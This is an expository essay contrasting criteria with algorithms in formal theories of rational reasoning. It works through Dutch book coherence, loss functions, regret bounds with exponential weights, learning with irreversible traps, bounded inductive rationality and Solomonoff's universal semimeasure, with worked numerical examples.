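# Criteria versus algorithms in formal theories of rational reasoning

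## Criteria, algorithms and loss functions

Formal theories of rational reasoning describe mathematically how a person or machine ought to form beliefs, make predictions and choose between actions. Some give a procedure to follow, while others give only a condition that a good procedure must meet, and leave open which procedures meet it, or whether any does. Regret bounds, which come from the study of repeated prediction and decision, are such conditions. So is Solomonoff optimality, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 papers on predicting sequences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a more recent one, the logical induction criterion, for reasoners who assign probabilities to mathematical statements they cannot yet prove.

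A *criterion* is a condition that a procedure either meets or fails and that does not specify how the procedure works. An *algorithm* is a definite procedure that turns inputs into beliefs, predictions or actions.

Sorting a list shows the difference between a criterion and an algorithm. The criterion is that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. Requiring ascending order alone would not be enough, because a program that always printed an empty list would satisfy it. Quicksort meets the criterion by picking one item, moving the smaller items to one side of it and the larger ones to the other, and then sorting each side the same way. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the two by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Both algorithms meet the criterion, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

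Quicksort and mergesort differ in speed, but counting their steps is a poor guide to which is faster. *Sorting and Proving* (2022), a post on a computer science blog, reports timing tests of both. When all the words in the list were distinct, quicksort made more comparisons and more copies than mergesort but finished almost 40% sooner, because it makes better use of the processor's fast memory. On the text of *War and Peace*, where words repeat, quicksort was slower than mergesort unless it had an extra step to set aside items equal to the pivot, the item it compares the others against.

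David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, built a research method on the same division and explained it in *Vision* (Marr, 1982) with the example of a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. The next level covers representation and algorithm (decimal digits, say, added from the right with carrying), and the lowest is the hardware. Marr turned the shoppers' expectations into four algebraic laws and wrote that these define addition. They don't quite define it, because a register that rolls over to zero at $100, like an odometer, also obeys all four. A criterion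 that looks complete can therefore still admit procedures that nobody would want.

In his own work on depth perception, Marr replaced an algorithm but kept the criterion it was meant to satisfy. He and Tomaso Poggio published two algorithms, in 1976 and 1979, for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use the first, but they kept their theory of what the matching has to achieve.

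### The Dutch book condition

The classical criterion for beliefs comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated a degree of belief as a price. Someone who believes a statement S to degree 0.51 will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is true and nothing otherwise. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable at the person's own prices, that together guarantee a loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who believes S and not-S each to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one bet pays out, so she gets back $1 and loses two cents whether or not S is true. If her degrees of belief summed to 0.98, the bookmaker would buy both bets from her for 98 cents, and she would again lose two cents. De Finetti called degrees of belief *coherent* if no Dutch book, a set of bets that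 guarantees a loss like this, can be made against them.

If someone's prices violate the axioms of probability (no price is negative, a tautology has price 1, and prices add for statements that exclude each other), some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. Coherence therefore requires only that prices obey the axioms, which does very little to determine what to believe. A person who gives rain tomorrow 0.5 and no rain 0.5 is coherent, and so is one who gives them 0.99 and 0.01, even if she picked the figures on a whim.

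Philosophers have disputed whether coherence is the right requirement. Nobody has to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of each bet would give the incoherent person a sure gain, which Alan Hájek has called a "Czech book". Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that people accept bets that look favourable to them as well as those that look exactly fair. Mathematics poses a more serious difficulty for a reasoner with limited time. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, that claim follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in the digit as in the sum, even from someone who has never computed the digit. Their own criterion weakens the Dutch book condition by counting, roughly, only the betting strategies that an efficient algorithm could construct.

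### Comparison classes

The Dutch book condition contains a "for every": for every finite set of bets at the person's prices, there is some possible outcome in which she does not lose. The three criteria named at the start have a "for every" too, and in each case it ranges over rivals of the reasoner. The set of rivals is the *comparison class*. Write C for that class, A for the reasoner's procedure, and D_n(A, c) for how far A has fallen behind a rival c after n rounds. The criteria then take one of two forms. Either the shortfall stays bounded,

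$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ there is a number } K_c \text{ with } D_n(A,c) \le K_c \text{ for all } n,$$

or the shortfall per round vanishes,

$$\text{for every } c \in C, \quad \limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{D_n(A,c)}{n} \le 0.$$

Requiring the shortfall per round to vanish is weaker than requiring the total shortfall to stay bounded. A total shortfall of √n after n rounds is 10 after a hundred rounds and 1,000 after a million, so it grows without bound, but the shortfall per round falls from 0.1 to 0.001. In the bounded form, the allowance K_c may differ for each rival c, and no single constant has to cover them all. The procedure A is chosen first and stays fixed, so it must meet the requirement for every c, whichever one turns out to matter.

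In a regret bound, c is an expert or a fixed strategy, and the shortfall is the extra loss from not following it. In Solomonoff optimality, c is any computable predictor, and the shortfall is extra prediction error, which must stay within a constant. In the logical induction criterion, c is a trader who bets against the reasoner's probabilities using an efficiently computable strategy. The shortfall is the trader's profit, which must not grow without bound while the trader's possible losses stay bounded.

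How hard a criterion is to satisfy depends heavily on the choice of C. If C contains only one rival, A can satisfy the criterion by copying it. But suppose the task is to predict a long series of coin tosses, and for every possible series C contains a forecaster who happens to predict it correctly. No procedure can match all of them, because for any A there is some series on which its expected error rate is at least one half, while one member of C predicts that series perfectly.

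### Loss functions

In machine learning, training a system means adjusting its internal numbers little by little to lower a score. This score, called the *loss function*, is computed from data and the system's outputs.

Statisticians use the term for something slightly more abstract. Kasy (2026), in *Statistical decision theory*, writes the loss as L(a, θ), where a is a decision and θ is the true state of the world, which the decision maker does not know. The *risk* of a decision rule is its expected loss, and it depends on θ. Suppose someone takes one reading X of an unknown quantity μ, with normally distributed error of variance 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. In Kasy's worked example, a person who reports α + βX runs a risk of

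$$\beta^2 + \bigl(\alpha + (\beta - 1)\mu\bigr)^2.$$

Reporting the reading as it stands (α = 0, β = 1) has a risk of 1 for every μ. Reporting half the reading has a risk of 1/4 + μ²/4, which is 0.25 if μ is 0 and 2.5 if μ is 3. Neither rule is better for every μ, so ranking them takes a further decision. One option is to average the risk over μ with chosen weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on 0, halving has the lower average risk when the variance of that distribution is below 3. The other option is to compare worst cases, which favours the unchanged reading because the risk of halving grows without limit as μ moves away from 0.

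The same thing happens with a comparison class. Performance is a list of numbers, one for each rival c, but training requires a single number. Someone has to choose weights for the rivals or use the worst case, and the original criterion may not determine that choice.

A loss function must also be *usable*. People must be able to compute it from finite data with the resources they have. It must be graded, so that a slightly better system gets a slightly lower score, and it must fall as the system gets closer to what its builders want. Suppose a sorting program is given lists of ten different numbers and always returns the right numbers in some order. A loss of 0 for a perfect result and 1 for anything else is easy to compute but hardly graded. A random shuffle passes once in 3,628,800 tries, and a program that always leaves one pair swapped scores no better. Counting the places where a number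 is followed by a smaller one is graded but misleading. The list 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has only one such place, while 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9 has five, although the first list needs twenty-five swaps of neighbours to sort and the second needs only five. A usable loss is the number of pairs in the wrong order, adjacent or not, which is 25 for the first list and 5 for the second.

### Existence, verification and training

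People often confuse three questions about a criterion: whether any algorithm meets it, whether anyone can tell that a given algorithm meets it, and whether anyone can train a system towards it.

A criterion can be well defined even if no algorithm meets it. The universal semimeasure, Solomonoff's ideal predictor, exists as a mathematical object, but no computer program can compute it. Even a criterion that some algorithm does meet may take too much computing in practice, and Herbert Simon, writing about economics, thought this case more important. Simon (1976), in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, called behaviour *substantively* rational when it suits the person's goals under the given constraints, and *procedurally* rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Someone choosing the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements can achieve both, since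 the simplex algorithm finds the substantively rational answer. The shortest tour through a set of cities is much harder to find. Checking all the tours would find it, but twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them. Simon saw no point in prescribing a solution if no procedure finds it with an acceptable amount of computing. He recalled that young economists who went to observe large American corporations after the Second World War discovered that managers had no use for the advice to set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue, because they had no way of finding out the figures.

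Simon's complaint is a good objection to any criterion that depends only on a reasoner's results, as all three of these do. The criteria are still useful, because we need an account of what a good result is before we can call a procedure good at producing one. But a proof that an algorithm meets a criterion does not answer his question about the resources the algorithm uses.

Whether a particular algorithm meets a criterion is a separate question. Lecture notes from Northeastern University (2018) give the usual requirement for sorting, which is that a proof must cover all legal inputs, including lists that are already in order and lists with repeated items. One badly sorted list is enough to refute a program, but however many lists it sorts correctly, proving it correct takes an argument about the code itself, such as induction on the length of the list. Such proofs exist for quicksort and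 mergesort, but there is no general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program sorts correctly.

Coherence is also harder to check than the example with two tickets suggests. Someone who gives a sentence of formal logic a probability of 0.9 is open to a sure loss if that sentence is a logical truth, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no procedure can determine in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. The question is decidable for simple combinations of "and", "or" and "not", but deciding it can be very slow. A reader's comment under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this with n statements, each of the form "p and not-q and r", and a ticket on each that costs 1 and pays n + 1 if the statement is true. Buying all the tickets costs n, so the buyer is certain to profit exactly when at least one of the statements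 must be true, whatever the facts are. Recognising the Dutch book therefore requires recognising that the statements joined by "or" form a tautology, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

A program can be trained without a way to verify that it meets the criterion. One trained to sort lists of up to a hundred numbers might reduce its count of wrongly ordered pairs to zero on every test and still fail on a list of a hundred and one. A proof that an algorithm meets a criterion, in turn, may provide no training signal. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm and proved that it meets their criterion, but by their own account it is impractical, because it wastes resources and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. Their proof shows that the criterion can be met, but it does not give engineers a number they could compute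 for another, faster system to check whether the last adjustment brought that system closer to meeting the criterion.

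## Regret bounds: doing nearly as well as every alternative in a class

Research on regret goes back to the 1950s, when David Blackwell, James Hannan and others studied how to make a long series of decisions without assuming anything about the process that produces the outcomes. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give the standard account. In their basic setting, a forecaster hears the predictions of N experts in each of T rounds, makes a prediction, and then learns the outcome. An "expert" can be anything that produces predictions, such as a person, a computer program or the rule that tomorrow will be like today. A loss function scores every prediction against the outcome. If the forecaster's total loss after T rounds is L̂_T and that of expert i is L_{i,T}, the *regret* with respect to expert i is

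$$R_{i,T} = \hat L_T - L_{i,T}.$$

The usual criterion is that regret against the best expert is *sublinear*, meaning that the regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. This must hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and wants it to fail.

Low regret means that a forecaster does nearly as well as the best expert in the class, not that its forecasts are accurate. If all sixteen experts in a class are wrong half the time, a forecaster with no regret may be wrong half the time too.

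### Exponential weights

Suppose the predictions are yes or no, and one of sixteen experts never makes a mistake, though nobody knows which one. The forecaster can follow the majority of the remaining experts and discard each expert who turns out to be wrong. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong too and are discarded, so the forecaster can make at most four mistakes.

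If no expert is perfect, this method may discard all of them. Halving an expert's weight after each of its mistakes avoids this. With sixteen experts, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound for weighted majority voting guarantees at most 33 mistakes if the best expert makes 10, and at most 250 if the best makes 100. The gap between the bound and the best expert's mistakes grows linearly with those mistakes, so regret per round need not shrink to zero.

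No deterministic rule for answering yes or no can guarantee that average regret vanishes. Suppose one expert always predicts yes, another always predicts no, and an opponent always chooses the outcome that the forecaster did not predict. After T rounds, the forecaster has been wrong T times and one of the experts has been wrong at most T/2 times, so average regret is at least 1/2. The forecaster can avoid this by giving an intermediate answer such as 0.5, which loses only half a point, or by choosing at random in a way that the opponent cannot foresee.

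The *exponential weights* algorithm uses intermediate answers:

1. Before the first round, give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, predict the weighted average of the experts' predictions.
3. After the outcome, multiply the weight of each expert by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that expert's loss in the round and η is a positive number, the learning rate.

After t rounds, expert i therefore has weight e^(−ηL_{i,t}). *Adaptive Online Learning for Gradient-Based Optimizers* (2019) describes a version called *Hedge*, in which the learner instead follows one expert, drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight, and the guarantee applies to expected regret.

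The proof follows the total weight W_t, which starts at N. After T rounds the total is at least as large as the weight of the best expert alone, so

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \ge -\eta \min_i L_{i,T} - \ln N.$$

The total also cannot stay large if the forecaster does badly. In each round it shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−ηℓ) over the experts. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the logarithm of that factor at no more than −η times the experts' average loss, plus η²/8. If the loss function is also convex, the forecaster's averaged prediction loses no more than the experts lose on average. Adding up the T rounds gives

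$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \le -\eta \hat L_T + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8},$$

and combining the two inequalities gives

$$\hat L_T - \min_i L_{i,T} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small η makes the first term large, because the algorithm is slow to abandon bad experts. A large η makes the second term large, because the algorithm overreacts to single rounds. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), and their sum is then

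$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

With 16 experts and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.15 and the total regret is at most about 37, or 0.037 a round. An expert who has lost 10 points more than the leader still has 23% of the leader's weight, and one who has lost 50 points more has less than a thousandth of it. Over a million rounds, the total bound rises to 1,177 but the bound per round falls to 0.0012. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, and for 1,000 rounds with a million experts it is 83.

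This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. A forecaster who does not know T can restart the algorithm with a new η at the start of periods that double in length, which makes the bound about 3.4 times as large. Lowering η gradually gives a smaller bound. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proved that with η = √(4 ln N / t) in round t, the regret is at most √(T ln N), or about 53 in the example. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses between 0 and L. The second term then becomes ηTL²/8, so the best bound obtainable by tuning η is L times as large.

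### The bound does not single out an algorithm

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the bound of √((T/2) ln N) cannot be improved in general, but other algorithms also have regret that grows as √T. One in their book weights each expert by the forecaster's regret towards that expert, and gives no weight to experts who have done worse than the forecaster. Its regret is at most √(TN), which is 126 in the example. This bound is weaker than the earlier one of 37, but the algorithm meets the same criterion of vanishing regret per round.

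*Follow the perturbed leader* adds a random number to each expert's past loss and copies the expert with the lowest sum, drawing new random numbers each round. It doesn't average predictions, but with suitably sized noise its expected regret also grows as √T. Someone who knows only that a forecaster has sublinear regret therefore cannot tell whether it keeps weights, averages predictions or uses random noise.

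The size of the bound gives some reason to prefer one algorithm to another, but their ranking can change with the data. If the forecaster knows in advance that the best expert will lose only L* in total, a different η lowers the bound for exponential weights to √(2L* ln N) + ln N. With sixteen experts and L* = 50, the bound is about 19, regardless of the number of rounds.

### Logarithmic loss

A common way to score probability forecasts is the *log loss*, which is −ln p if the forecaster gave probability p to what happened. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it does not. The loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the bound for losses between 0 and 1 does not apply. *Lecture 2*, notes from a University of Washington course on online learning, points out that the log loss is *exp-concave*, meaning that e raised to minus the loss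 is a concave function of the forecast. Exp-concavity leads to a much stronger bound.

Give each expert i a starting weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and let P_i be the probability that expert i assigns to the whole sequence of outcomes. The *Bayesian mixture* assigns to that sequence the probability

$$P = \sum_j w_j P_j \ge w_i P_i.$$

The total log loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Taking logarithms therefore gives, for every expert i,

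$$\hat L_T \le L_{i,T} + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The regret to expert i is at most ln(1/w_i), regardless of the number of rounds T. With sixteen equally weighted experts, this bound is about 2.77.

The mixture is exponential weights with η = 1. Under log loss, multiplying an expert's weight by e^(−loss) means multiplying it by the probability the expert gave to the outcome, as Bayes' rule requires. The total weight is then multiplied by exactly the probability the mixture gave to the outcome, so this proof doesn't need the η²/8 that Hoeffding's inequality added in each round of the earlier one.

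Suppose it rains on 80 days out of 100. An expert who always gives rain a probability of 0.8 loses 50.0 in total, and one who always gives it 0.5 loses 69.3. An equal mixture of the two can be formed without knowing in advance which expert is better, and it loses 50.7, only 0.7 more than the better expert.

The class can be infinite, as long as the weights add up to 1. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the regret to the tenth expert is at most 10 ln 2, or about 6.9. This is the bounded form of the criterion, with a separate bound for each expert. The same inequality holds for Solomonoff's universal mixture, with programs as the experts. Both this bound and the one for exponential weights hold even if none of the experts is right.

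### When the learner acts

Predicting rain does not change the weather, so once the outcome is known, the forecaster can score every expert and calculate its own regret. A learner who acts usually sees only the reward of the action it took, so it cannot calculate its regret from the record of one run. For example, a gambler who wins 600 times in 1,000 plays on one slot machine may have no regret, or may have a regret of 300 because the machine next to it pays out nine times in ten.

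Slot machines are still manageable, because a gambler can try the other machine later and lose little by waiting. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who starts from requirements like regret bounds, notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) that algorithms with guaranteed sublinear regret exist for such *bandit* problems. These algorithms explore enough to find the better machine and then mostly play it.

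The situation changes if an action can affect all later rewards. Suppose a learner goes either left or right at the start and cannot turn back. In environment A, going left leads to a reward of 1 in each of T rounds, and going right leads to a reward of 0 in each. In environment B it is the other way round. The best policy earns T in either environment. A policy that goes left with probability p earns pT on average in A and (1−p)T in B, so its regrets are

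$$(1-p)T \text{ in A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad pT \text{ in B}.$$

A policy's regrets in the two environments add up to T, so the larger one is at least T/2, and no policy has sublinear regret in both. The learner can tell which environment it is in from the first reward, but by then the information is useless.

Tossing a coin (p = 1/2) gives the smallest possible worst-case regret, even though a learner that does so has learned nothing. That regret is 500 here, whereas exponential weights would keep it below 19 in a prediction problem with two experts and 1,000 rounds. The regret is lower in the prediction problem because a forecaster who predicts badly in the first round can still do well in the second.

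Kosoy calls a state a *trap* if reaching it forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an untried action could lead to either lasting high reward or disaster, so a learner cannot safely ignore it or safely try it.

### Excluding traps

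Most regret bounds for learners that act assume there are no traps. Some assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, and others that the environment returns to its starting state after each episode. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), covers a very wide range of environments and concludes that sublinear regret is impossible in general, but that it follows from a weaker property called *asymptotic optimality in mean* if mistakes are recoverable.

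Asymptotic optimality requires only that the learner eventually do as well as it can from where it is. A learner that went right in environment A meets this requirement at once, because all its actions are now equally bad. Worse, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) points out that an asymptotically optimal learner has to explore every trap in case it leads to high reward. This weaker criterion is achievable, but it no longer gives the learner a reason to avoid irreversible mistakes.

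Using the ordinary criterion and hoping that there are no traps is dangerous too. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), it is well known that learners built for sublinear regret in trap-free environments fall into traps where traps exist. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal. If he had been strictly required to rule out every such missed opportunity, he would have had to jump.

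### Averaging over a prior

Another approach is to give each environment μ a prior probability ζ(μ) and average the regrets:

$$\text{Bayesian regret of } \pi = \sum_\mu \zeta(\mu)\,\text{Reg}_T(\pi,\mu).$$

If environment A has a probability of 0.9, always going left has a Bayesian regret of 0.1T, the lowest possible. With this prior, going left is best, whereas a coin toss was best under the worst-case criterion. But 0.1T still grows in proportion to T, so the prior alone does not produce a sublinear bound. If A and B are equally likely, every policy has a Bayesian regret of T/2, so the average does not rank them.

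Bayesian regret works well when learning is possible. If some policy has sublinear regret in every environment on a finite list, its average regret is also sublinear, and a policy that minimises the average can do no worse. The minimising policy must therefore have sublinear regret in every environment with positive prior probability. The argument assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is on the list. A policy can do very badly in an environment with zero prior probability without affecting its Bayesian regret.

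Kosoy obtained a sublinear Bayesian regret bound with traps present by letting the learner delegate individual decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best action. The learner repeatedly draws an environment from its current beliefs and follows a policy that is optimal for that environment. Before each action, it checks whether the action is safe in every environment it still considers plausible, and delegates if not. Always delegating would not guarantee this bound, because a safe advisor may rarely choose the best action.

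For a learner that looks about H rounds ahead, Kosoy's theorem bounds the regret by a multiple of H^(3/4) and the number of delegations by a multiple of H^(1/4). The multiplying factors are large. One of them is N^(3/2), where N is the number of possible environments. With 16 environments, this factor is 64, and even if all the other factors were 1, H would have to exceed 16.7 million rounds before the regret bound fell below the maximum possible regret.

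Kosoy's theorem also requires a finite number of states, so that the learner may see the same state many times. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states. Their learner asks a mentor for help in states that are not close to any it has seen, and it assumes that what the mentor did in one state is a good guide to similar ones. They prove that the regret and the number of requests are both sublinear. But they measure regret against the mentor, so a learner with a poor mentor can meet the criterion and still perform poorly.

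The rate is also very slow if it takes many numbers to describe a state. With n numbers, the regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so for n = 10, halving the bound on regret per round takes about four million times as many rounds. These results assume that someone reliable is available to prevent irrecoverable mistakes, instead of assuming that all mistakes are recoverable.

### Incomplete models

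A prior over complete environments is hard to justify if the world is more complicated than any model the learner can hold. An *incomplete model* describes only some regularities. Formally, it is a set of environments that share those regularities. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning with such models.

Suppose going left always earns a reward of 1 in odd-numbered rounds, while the rewards in even-numbered rounds depend on something the learner cannot model. An incomplete model can specify the rule for the odd rounds and leave the even ones unrestricted. A policy's value under the model is what it earns in the worst environment consistent with the model. If the even rounds may give no reward whatever the learner does, the best policy has a value of T/2 over T rounds, and regret is the shortfall from that amount. Realizability now requires only that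 the true environment be consistent with at least one of the models on the list.

This benchmark is lower than before, so a learner that earns T/2 has no regret in this sense, even if someone who understood the even rounds could have earned T. With traps, if a single incomplete model contains both environments A and B, its best guaranteed value is T/2, and a coin toss achieves it with no regret. If A and B are separate models, the learner must match the best policy for whichever one is true, which is again impossible. Incomplete models therefore help when an environment is too complex to describe, but their builder still has to choose a class in which learning is possible.

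### Bounded inductive rationality

All these repairs still refer to rewards that some other policy would have earned. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), an agent faces a series of decision problems, chooses one option from each and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory avoids this reference to other policies' rewards by defining rewards only for the options the agent chooses.

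One reason for leaving them out is a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a₀ pays 1/2. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses a₀ earns 1/2, while a₁ would have paid 1 under that rule. An agent that chooses a₁ earns nothing, while a₀ would have paid 1/2. A deterministic agent therefore has a regret of 1/2 in every round, whichever option it chooses.

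Random choices that are independent of the payoffs can bring the regret per round down to zero, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not want a theory of rationality to depend on them. They also object that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about choices that someone else has predicted, option a₁ is worth 1/4 + p/2, where p is the agent's own probability of choosing a₁, and option a₂ is always worth p/4 more than a₁. An agent that always chooses a₁ earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always chooses a₂ earns 1/4 and has no regret. Decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem, but it is hard to see why an agent that learns from its rewards should aim for the lower reward.

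Their own criterion requires an agent to state an estimate e_t of its reward r_t as well as make a choice. The comparison class is a set of *hypotheses*. In each round, a hypothesis h consists of a recommended option and a promised reward h_t. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions.

*No overestimation* means that the agent's estimates are not too high on average in the long run:

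$$\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

*Coverage* concerns the rounds in which a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate (h_t > e_t). If there are only finitely many such rounds, nothing further is required. If there are infinitely many, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by taking its recommended option in some set of rounds M, and the hypothesis must have fallen ever further short of its promises there:

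$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t - h_t) \to -\infty,$$

as T runs through the rounds in which h_t > e_t.

Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 meets the coverage condition because no promise can be higher. Satisfying both is demanding. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, for example, one hypothesis recommends a₀ and promises 1/2. Its promise is always right, so testing can never refute it, and the agent's estimate must be at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then earn 1/2 on average, which it can do only by choosing a₀ almost all the time.

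The promises are meant to prevent misleading tests. Suppose each problem is a choice between numbers, and the agent receives the number it picks. Always picking the largest is best. But if the agent tries this rule mostly when all the numbers are small, and a worse rule mostly when some are large, the worse rule can have the higher average reward. A hypothesis can promise less when all the numbers are small, so comparing its reward with its promise accounts for how much reward was available.

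Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that uses an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. All accounts also receive small allowances, so that no hypothesis is permanently excluded. If the hypotheses are computable within a given time limit, up to a constant factor, the agent needs only slightly more time than that. It does need more, provided that it faces real choices and estimates less than 1 infinitely often. Otherwise, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

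If an agent that satisfies the criterion can efficiently identify an option that guarantees at least L_t in each round t, and the hypotheses include all efficiently computable ones, its average reward in the long run is at least the average of the L_t. A similar result holds for options whose rewards are unpredictable to an agent with limited computing power. For example, over a series of choices between 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, the agent learns to take the 0.6, assuming that nobody can predict those digits efficiently. Two agents that satisfy the criterion can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents that minimise regret end up defecting. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, because mutual defection also satisfies the criterion.

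The agent can compute the sums in the two conditions from its own record, which is an advantage over regret. But the conditions concern only the limit, and performance over a finite number of rounds depends on details that the criterion leaves open. In one example from the paper, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(i²t) in round t. After 1,000 rounds, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most 0.012 on average, but the tenth hypothesis would need about 10⁴³ rounds to save up enough from its allowance to bid 1. An allowance of 1/(i²√t), which also meets the criterion, cuts this wait to about 2,600 rounds but raises the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds to 0.10.

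The criterion does not protect the agent from traps either. It concerns only the best choice in the current round, and the auction satisfies it for any sequence of rewards. If an agent goes right in environment A and receives nothing ever after, its average estimate falls to zero, and it still counts as boundedly rational.

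## Solomonoff optimality: predicting nearly as well as every program

The experts in Solomonoff's universal mixture are, in effect, all computer programs. Solomonoff wanted to predict how a long sequence of symbols would continue, using only past data, without anyone first formulating scientific laws.

### The universal semimeasure

Suppose the data are a sequence of 0s and 1s. Choose a *universal monotone machine* U, a computer that can imitate any other of its kind. It reads a string of bits, its program, from left to right, and prints 0s and 1s that it cannot later erase. Now toss a fair coin for every bit that U reads. A program p that is |p| bits long comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), which is 1 in 1,024 for a 10-bit program and about 1 in a million for a 20-bit one. The *universal semimeasure* M gives a finite sequence x the probability that U's output begins with x. Leike and Hutter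 (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write it as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum includes a program only if U finishes printing x on reading the program's last bit. Otherwise it would count the same coin tosses more than once. To predict the next symbol, divide one such probability by another:

$$M(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}.$$

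Suppose that x is 01010101 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only two programs print it. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 14 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight of the longer one, so M assigns a probability of 16/17, or about 94%, to the next symbol being 0. If the next symbol is 1, the shorter program drops out of the sum and the longer one determines all later predictions.

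Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so these two can add up to less than M(x). A function that allows this gap is called a *semimeasure*, whereas a probability measure does not allow it. Scaling the two predictions up until they add to 1 closes the gap and keeps all the guarantees below.

M can also be built as a mixture of predictors, the form used in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026):

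$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Here ν ranges over all *lower semicomputable* semimeasures, meaning those for which some program can produce increasing lower bounds that converge to ν(x), although we may never know how close they are. K(ν) is the length of the shortest such program. Feeding coin tosses to any monotone machine gives a semimeasure of this kind, and every such semimeasure arises this way, up to a constant factor. The two constructions of M also agree up to a constant factor. The mixture gives simpler bounds, so M denotes the mixture from here on.

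### Dominance and the error bounds

Suppose μ is the true source of the data and is one of the semimeasures in the mixture. As in any Bayesian mixture, M(x) is at least as large as the term for μ alone:

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad\text{for every } x.$$

This property is *dominance*. Taking logarithms, as before, gives a bound on log loss, now measured in bits:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)} + K(\mu).$$

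If the shortest program for μ is 100 bits long, M's total log loss is at most 100 bits (about 69 nats, the natural-logarithm units used earlier) more than that of a predictor that knew μ from the start, however long the sequence. Over a million symbols, that averages at most 0.0001 bits per symbol, but over the first hundred, the bound guarantees nothing better than always forecasting 0.5, which loses exactly 100 bits.

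If μ is a deterministic sequence, a predictor that knows μ loses nothing, so M loses at most 100 bits in total. M loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can make at most 100 such errors. Dominance does not limit when these errors happen, and the last could come after a billion correct predictions.

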